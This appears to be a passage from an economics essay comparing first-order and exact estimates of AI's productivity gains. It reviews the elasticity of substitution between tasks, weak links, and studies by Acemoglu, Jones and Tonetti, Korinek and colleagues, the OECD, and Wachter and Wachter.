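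Economists faced this problem in March 2022, when they tried to predict what would happen if Germany lost its supply of Russian gas. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) review a forecast they made with colleagues. One calculation applied the second-order formula to a 30% fall in gas imports. Gas imports were worth 1.2% of national spending, which gives a first-order loss of about 0.4%. For the second-order term, the forecasters had to assume how much this share would rise. They assumed it would quadruple to 4.8%, which raised the predicted loss to about 1%.

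The assumption matters because losses are very sensitive to the elasticity when it is near zero. Moll and colleagues give the example of a simple economy where gas accounts for 1% of costs and its supply falls by 20%. Output falls by 20% if the elasticity is zero, by 2.7% if it is 0.05, and by 0.2% if it is one. Substitution also becomes easier with time, and is easier for an economy than for a single factory. A glassmaker may be unable to switch fuels overnight, but it can convert its furnace over several months, and its customers can import glass in the meantime.

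Their full analysis predicted a loss of 1% to 3% in the first year, while studies funded by trade unions and business groups predicted 6% to 12%. Russia cut off the gas that summer. German gas use fell by about 20%, and GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic forecasts. But it doesn't confirm the assumed share of 4.8%, because Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with other imports and nobody can observe how GDP would have grown without the cutoff.

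### Limits of the second-order account

Baqaee and Farhi's model is static and represents the passage of time only by contrasting immobile labor with mobile labor. The actual speed of adjustment depends on how easily workers can change industries or move to another region. Like Hulten's theorem, the model holds the supplies of labor and capital fixed and assumes an efficient economy, without markups or other distortions.

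## Is a first-order estimate good enough for AI?

For gains as small as those Acemoglu expects, the first-order formula is accurate enough. We can check it against the closed form for mobile labor by treating each task as a use of labor and setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the value Acemoglu himself adopts. In his calculation, AI cuts costs by 14.4% on tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy. In logarithms, the first-order gain is 0.72% and the exact gain is 0.69%. His published 0.66% is lower than both because he multiplied by the fraction saved. (The 0.77% given earlier applied the logarithm to the labor saving alone.)

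The formula does much worse when gains are large. Suppose AI improves tasks that make up half the economy and leaves the other half unchanged. The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting level, again with an elasticity of 0.5. The second-order column assumes mobile labor.

| Productivity gain in half of tasks | First-order | Second-order | Exact, labor mobile | Exact, labor immobile |
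|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 31.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The second-order correction works well for a tenfold gain but fails for a thousandfold one. However productive the improved half of the tasks becomes, the exact answer levels off at four times starting output if workers can move between tasks, and at twice starting output if they can't. Unlimited output from the improved tasks would double total output even if nobody changed jobs, and moving everyone to the unimproved tasks would then double it again.

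### Which way the error runs

When tasks are complements and the set of improved tasks is fixed, the first-order estimate is too high, as in every row of the table. After a tenfold productivity gain with mobile labor, the improved tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 24%. When tasks are substitutes, the estimate is too low. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, mobile labor and the same gain, the improved tasks' share rises to 91% and output rises 5.5-fold, compared with a first-order estimate of 3.2-fold.

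Acemoglu's version of the formula uses the fractional cost saving instead of a logarithm. A tenfold productivity gain is a 90% cost saving, so his method would give an output gain of 45% (0.50 × 0.90). The exact gain is 82% even if labor is immobile, so his method's estimate is too low. Complementarity is therefore a good objection to large estimates that use logarithms, but it doesn't show that Acemoglu's figure is too high.

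The evidence on whether tasks are complements is thin. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which they trace to an estimate for just three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one (complements) to above one (substitutes).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue for a lower elasticity between tasks, 0.3, based on how readily firms replace labor with capital. When wages rise, firms cut back on labor-intensive tasks and automate some tasks. The elasticity between capital and labor reflects both responses, so it should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that finds an average capital–labor elasticity of 0.3, but two recent studies they cite find 0.4 to 0.7, which would be consistent with a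 task elasticity of 0.5.

Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if computers complement other inputs. But the share rose in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper quickly.

### Gains that spread to other tasks

The error comes from uneven gains, so it shrinks as improvement spreads and disappears if every task improves equally. In the economy where half of the tasks have become ten times as productive and labor is mobile, the other half now accounts for 76% of spending. Doubling productivity in that half raises output by 65%, while its original weight would imply 41%.

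Even when tasks are complements, a forecast can be too low if AI later improves tasks that the forecaster left out. The error would be in the exposure figure rather than in Hulten's formula.

Jones and Tonetti find that this kind of spreading caused most past growth. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. For US private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining this with data on output and income shares, they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as fast, US TFP growth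 would have been at least 87% lower.

These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. When Jones and Tonetti halve the measured rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### What would infinite software be worth?

The same paper asks what would happen if the tasks that software performs became infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. The first-order formula in logarithms would give an infinite gain, but Jones and Tonetti find that GDP would rise by only about 2%. Their formula is:

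New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(θ/(1−θ))

Here s is the initial share of the improved tasks in GDP and θ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If θ is 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 1/(1 − s), so for a small share the percentage gain roughly equals the share. Infinite software adds less than 1% with the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, and about 6% with an elasticity of 0.75.

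The formula also assumes competitive markets. It covers only the tasks that software does now, but much of the interest in AI comes from the possibility that software will take over tasks that people do. It also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it is the same as the closed form for immobile labor. If the workers and equipment that software no longer needs were equally useful elsewhere, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s).

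That last assumption matters little for software but a lot when the automated share of the economy is larger. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and report a gain of 18% (the formula gives 19%). In a later article by Jones, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the share is a half and the gain is 19%. Those figures imply an elasticity of 0.2. The table shows how much GDP would rise if the resources stayed idle and if they moved.

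| Tasks made infinitely productive | Elasticity | Freed resources idle | Freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work (a half) | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| Cognitive work (a half) | 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

Neither column is a forecast, because many accountants and programmers could find other work, but few would be as productive as the electricians and nurses already doing that work. Still, a 19% gain from automating all cognitive work is close to a lower bound for the elasticities Jones and Tonetti use, because it leaves out anything the people AI replaces would produce in other jobs.

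### How long do weak links last?

Weak links are tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't substitute for them. Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to their model to see how long weak links would hold back growth. In this loop, research produces ideas, which improve machines. Better machines raise output, and some of the extra output goes into more research.

In the main simulation, automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether firms eventually automate every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

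In their fastest simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In updated slides by Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth on the fastest path reaches 13% by 2040 instead. Part of this speed comes from the starting growth rate, which in the March version is 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate.

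Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback, for the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it:

Feedback ≈ (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − θ)) / GDP growth

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the result is below one and explodes if it is above one. For private business, inputs of 0.5%, 1.7%, an elasticity of 0.3 and GDP growth of 3% give a result just under one. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 with the other inputs unchanged gives 1.3. A modest change in the elasticity, which is uncertain, can therefore determine whether the model ends in steady or explosive growth, though this is little help in predicting the next few decades.

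Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model treats ideas as a single stock that benefits all tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, companies would have strong incentives to aim research at whatever was holding production back. This is a good objection because complementarity makes bottleneck tasks more valuable to improve. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. But capital in the model can already accumulate and replace people within a task, so digital workers would change the result only if they were good at the tasks that machines still do badly. Coey hasn't built a model with these features and acknowledges that doing so is much harder than suggesting them.

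The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects automation much sooner. Its author predicts that general-purpose robots will be able to replace typical human labor by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would miss most of any recent break in the trend. But the author's main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long cognitive tasks, and the claim that physical tasks will follow the same pattern is mostly extrapolation. The author also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That doesn't follow, because the author still expects limits such as energy supply to remain, and the elasticity would determine how much those limits constrain growth.

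### Estimates that let the weights change

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, compare the first-order formula with an exact calculation. They describe three scenarios for 2030, in which AI performs or assists with 4%, 12% or 30% of the work that people did in 2024. AI raises productivity on that work by 35%, 57% and more than 100%, respectively. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

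Their exact formula for TFP is the closed form for mobile labor, with an elasticity of 0.5. For the substantial scenario, they report a gain of 2.9%, compared with 3.2% to first order. The TFP columns below, in logarithms, come from applying the formula to the other scenarios and repeating the calculation with an elasticity of 2. The last column shows their GDP results in ordinary percentages.

| Scenario | First-order TFP gain | Exact, elasticity 0.5 | Exact, elasticity 2 | GDP gain |
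|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 3.2% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 14.4% | 12.2% | 19.9% | 32.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the first-order formula overstates the TFP gain by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.5, whereas the choice of scenario changes the gain about twentyfold. The model may also exaggerate complementarity, because it applies the same elasticity of 0.5 even to two instances of the same task, such as a contract review done with AI and one done without it. Most clients would probably regard those as close substitutes.

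The elasticity matters more for Tamkin and McCrory's estimate from Claude conversations, because they assume a fivefold speedup on each affected task. Their inputs imply a weight of about 7% for those tasks and a first-order TFP gain of about 11% over ten years. If all these tasks improve equally, the closed form gives a gain of about 8% with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 25% with an elasticity of 2.

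GDP rises by much more than TFP in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios because firms invest. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. This increase depends on how much extra capital investors supply when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3%. If it increased the stock by only 1%, GDP would rise by 21% instead of 32%. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP would rise by 43%. This uncertainty affects GDP forecasts more than the first-order formula's error does at an elasticity of 0.5.

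In principle, capital accumulation could raise output without limit. If machines can do enough of the work cheaply enough, they can produce the resources to build ever more machines. Acemoglu excludes this possibility by assuming condition (9), without which output in his model would not be finite.

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, combines experimental estimates of AI's benefits with data on which activities are exposed to AI and how fast firms might adopt it. It calculates gains by industry, then adds them up with a model in which prices adjust. The resulting estimate is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and puts the contribution to TFP growth at up to 0.9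 points a year. The largest gains are in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work, so Baumol's cost disease could hold back the total.

The OECD estimates are several times Acemoglu's, even though they come from a model that allows for this drag. The average gain per task doesn't explain much of the gap. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* averages seven studies to get a gain of 37%, compared with Acemoglu's labor saving of 27%. Most of the gap must come from how much work AI affects, how quickly firms adopt it, and the links between industries.

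Shifts in spending between industries can also help growth. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In this projection, most of the boost to annual growth eventually fades, but the changing mix of industries permanently adds just under 0.04 percentage points a year.

### Inferring the gain from investment

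Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI must become to justify what companies are spending on it, without relying on task studies. Total capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates put the total at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

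Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. A company invests until the return on its last unit of capital equals the cost. If productivity jumps, the return rises above the cost, and the company adds capital until the two are equal again. The best amount of capital in their model is therefore proportional to productivity, so the surge in investment reveals how large a jump the companies expect. Productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected for 2027.

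With no further jumps, this adds a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. They call this their moderate scenario and describe it as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates. If more jumps of the same size are possible, each with a 50% chance per year over two years, the range reaches up to 58 points.

The comparison with task-based estimates makes the gap look larger than it is. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a gain in TFP, while the 5 points are a gain in GDP and include the effect of the investment. His GDP estimates range from 0.93% to 1.56%, so the gain in the moderate scenario is about three to five times as large, although it occurs in less than half the time. It also falls between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who use a task-based model. Different assumptions about AI's reach and benefits can therefore account for a gap of this size without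 any change to the formula.

The method measures what companies must believe for their spending to make sense, and those beliefs could be wrong. US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, shortly before the industry's crash. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, though their figure includes the companies' spending worldwide. They acknowledge that growth could stall if AI and physical production are complements, but they represent this only as uncertainty about whether further jumps will occur.
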